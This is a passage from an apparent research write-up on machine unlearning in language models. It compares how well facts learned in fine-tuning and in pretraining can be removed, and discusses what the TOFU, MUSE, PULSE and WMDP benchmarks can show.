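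The argument for fine-tuned facts is sound but has two limits. Going back to θ₀ also discards everything else the model learned in fine-tuning, which on TOFU would include the authors it is supposed to remember. And gradient ascent may not find a perfect solution even when one exists, as the titles that Hu and colleagues recovered show.

To isolate the effect of training stage, an experiment could put the same invented facts into one model's pretraining text and another model's fine-tuning data, repeated equally often. The evaluator would then unlearn the facts from both models and run RTT. If only the pretrained facts came back, that would mean the birthdays were easy to remove because they were learned late.

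### What each kind of benchmark can show

*PULSE* (2025) tests the two kinds of knowledge separately and reports that the widely used benchmarks TOFU, MUSE and MLLMU-Bench test only knowledge gained by fine-tuning. A method that succeeds on these benchmarks may still fail on hazardous biology learned in pretraining, as gradient difference did after succeeding on the birthdays. Developers shouldn't take a good TOFU score as evidence that a model is safe to release.

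If an unlearning method can't remove facts that the model learned recently and that little else depends on, it is unlikely to remove older, more entangled ones. The high recovery rate for the birthdays after RMU is therefore stronger evidence against the method than another failure on WMDP would be.

A company that has fine-tuned a model on customer records and has to delete one is closer to the situation in the birthday experiment, so failures to unlearn pretrained facts don't settle what unlearning can do for it. If the company kept the weights from before fine-tuning, it can also fine-tune them again without the record, which removes the record for certain and takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.

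Shallow fine-tuning can't explain the results for CIR and Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), because both methods were tested on WMDP questions that Llama 3.1 8B could already answer, and MCU was also tested on the Years set. The results may have other limits.
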